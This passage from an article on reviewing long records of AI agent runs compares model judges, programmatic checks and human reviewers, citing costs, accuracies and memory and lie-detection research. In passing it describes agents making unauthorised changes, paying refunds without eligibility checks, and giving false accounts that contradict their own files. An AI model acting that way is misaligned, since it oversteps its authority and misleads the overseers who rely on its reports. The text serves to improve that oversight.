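| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | 69.5% | 64.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 60.1% | 46.8% |

A judge that searches a recording can miss details, such as the pentagon in the logo, if it never opens a screenshot that shows them. Across the whole benchmark, GPT-5.5 opened an average of 12 screenshots per recording, about a tenth of the typical total, and evidently chose them well. Gemma 4 31B opened one, the minimum its instructions required.

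The comparison does not isolate the effect of searching, because the judges that read everything at once received smaller screenshots, in some cases merged four to an image. The software around the model also affects scores. Qwen 3.6 27B scored 71.6% with one set of tools and 51.2% with another.

These tools only helped the judge read a fixed recording. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) also covers judges that can open the agent's files, rerun its code or query a database. These judges can get evidence that the record may not contain, so they can settle questions that can't be settled from the record alone. But the survey found that their gains were uneven on tests of preferences between answers, where there may be little to look up.

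### Human readers

People also struggle with long records. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies in which participants missed errors and felt overwhelmed by lists of an agent's actions. Summaries were shorter but could hide the errors. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), which reviews this research, describes an error-finding interface that raised people's confidence more than their accuracy. It also cites interviews with 17 developers who mostly relied on spot checks and rules of thumb.

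Better presentation can help people read long records. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), 20 people with experience of coding agents answered questions about what had gone wrong in ten excerpts from real sessions. They did better with a visual display of the steps than with the software's ordinary log.

Research on memory suggests another difficulty. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues asked volunteers to hold a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds, and in another trial to do the same and then keep the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed slightly. About two-thirds chose to repeat the longer trial, although it involved more total pain. Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) found that patients' memories of a colonoscopy depended mainly on the worst moment and the last few minutes, a pattern called the peak-end rule. The procedure's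 length made little difference, which psychologists call duration neglect.

These people were remembering their own pain, whereas a reviewer reads about somebody else's actions and can scroll back, so the effects may be smaller in transcript review or may not occur at all. If they do occur, a reviewer who writes a verdict from memory might be too lenient towards an agent that made 40 small unauthorised changes and ended with a helpful summary. Counting violations while reading would be an easy precaution. Baron and Hershey's experiments on outcome bias provide more direct evidence that endings influence judgments of decisions.

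People are also poor at recognising lies. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined studies with more than 24,000 participants, who classified 54% of statements correctly, where guessing would give 50%. They recognised 61% of truthful statements and 47% of lies. Most participants were judging strangers, without special training or any way to check the facts.

A reviewer who has only an agent's account of its work is in a similar position, although the cues in a chatbot's text may differ from those in human speech. A reviewer who also has the tool results can compare them with the account and doesn't need to judge sincerity. For example, many of the false statements the auditor found in LH-Deception contradicted a file in the same round. The lesson that carries over best is to spend time checking claims rather than deciding whether the agent sounds honest.

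### What a careful reading costs

Reviewers spent 212.5 hours classifying AgentHorizon's 850 failures, or 15 minutes each. At the median length, that is about seven seconds per step. This review was fairly easy because the swapped instructions had already created the mismatch, and the reviewers mostly had to confirm and classify it. Two other stages of review took another 2.9 hours per recording. Even then, the researchers discarded 327 of the 850 candidate successes because they couldn't resolve doubts about them.

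Labelling every step costs more. In OSWorld-Pro, annotators spent 5 to 20 hours on each task, for runs averaging 55 steps. GPT-5.6 Sol labelled the same runs for about 82 cents each, and in AgentHorizon GPT-5.5 cost about 40 cents per recording. At those prices, a developer can afford to have a model review every run but can afford human review for only a few.

Using models to read records is most useful for questions that they answer nearly as well as people. GPT-5.6 Sol's estimates of how much of a task the agent had completed differed from the human labels by 7 percentage points on average, compared with 4 for a second person's estimates. The model would be a poor substitute for a person in judging whether a subgoal had been possible.

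### When less evidence gives a better verdict

Extra evidence can distract a reader and make its judgments less accurate, although a perfect reader wouldn't have this problem. In AgentRewardBench, the judge based on GPT-4o mini had a precision of 64.5% when it saw a screenshot of the final page. Adding a text description of the page's structure lowered this to 62.1%. The difference is small and the model is old, so this is only weak evidence that extra material distracts judges.

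A simple calculation shows when a snapshot is the better choice. Suppose that half the runs are successes, that a snapshot settles a share s of the cases, and that the judge reads those cases with accuracy a and does no better than chance on the rest. Overall accuracy is then

sa + ½(1 − s).

If a is 98%, judging from the snapshot is more accurate than reading the full record with 80.9% accuracy whenever s is above about 64%. But this average can hide a fault that the snapshot never shows. If the snapshot is the final reply, s is 0 for a refund paid without an eligibility check, and good results on other faults don't make up for that. A judge that reads the full record badly would still be more useful for this fault, provided it did better than chance.

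AgentRewardBench compares language models that read about a run with programs that check its result. The programs come from the tests that supplied the tasks, and they look for things such as an exact answer or the right final page. Their precision was 83.8%, well above that of any of the language models, but they passed only 55.9% of the successful runs. One program required the answer "Acadia National Park" and would have failed an agent that gave it in a full sentence. The table shows the success rates that each method gave two agents on one set of web tasks.

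| Agent | Experts | Language-model judge | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |

The judge was too lenient and the programs were too strict, and both ranked the agents incorrectly. The programs would still be the better filter for choosing runs to train on, because discarding a good run usually does less damage than teaching a model to repeat a bad one. Neither is adequate for measuring an agent's capability without some expert review.

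The choice of snapshot matters as much as its length. When an AgentHorizon judge received only the instruction and the final screenshot, its balanced accuracy was 49.1%, no better than guessing. The final screenshot shows whatever was open when the recording stopped. For the logo, a better snapshot would be the exported file, which shows the pentagon at full size without requiring the judge to review 115 steps of competent drawing.

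A short extract can do the same for a question about history. To check a refund, a reviewer needs only the log entries for the eligibility check and the payment, in order, from a log that the agent can't edit. But somebody has to know the rule before choosing those entries. At the food-ordering company, a person had to read whole conversations and find out what was going wrong before anyone could pick out the relevant lines about carts and allergies.
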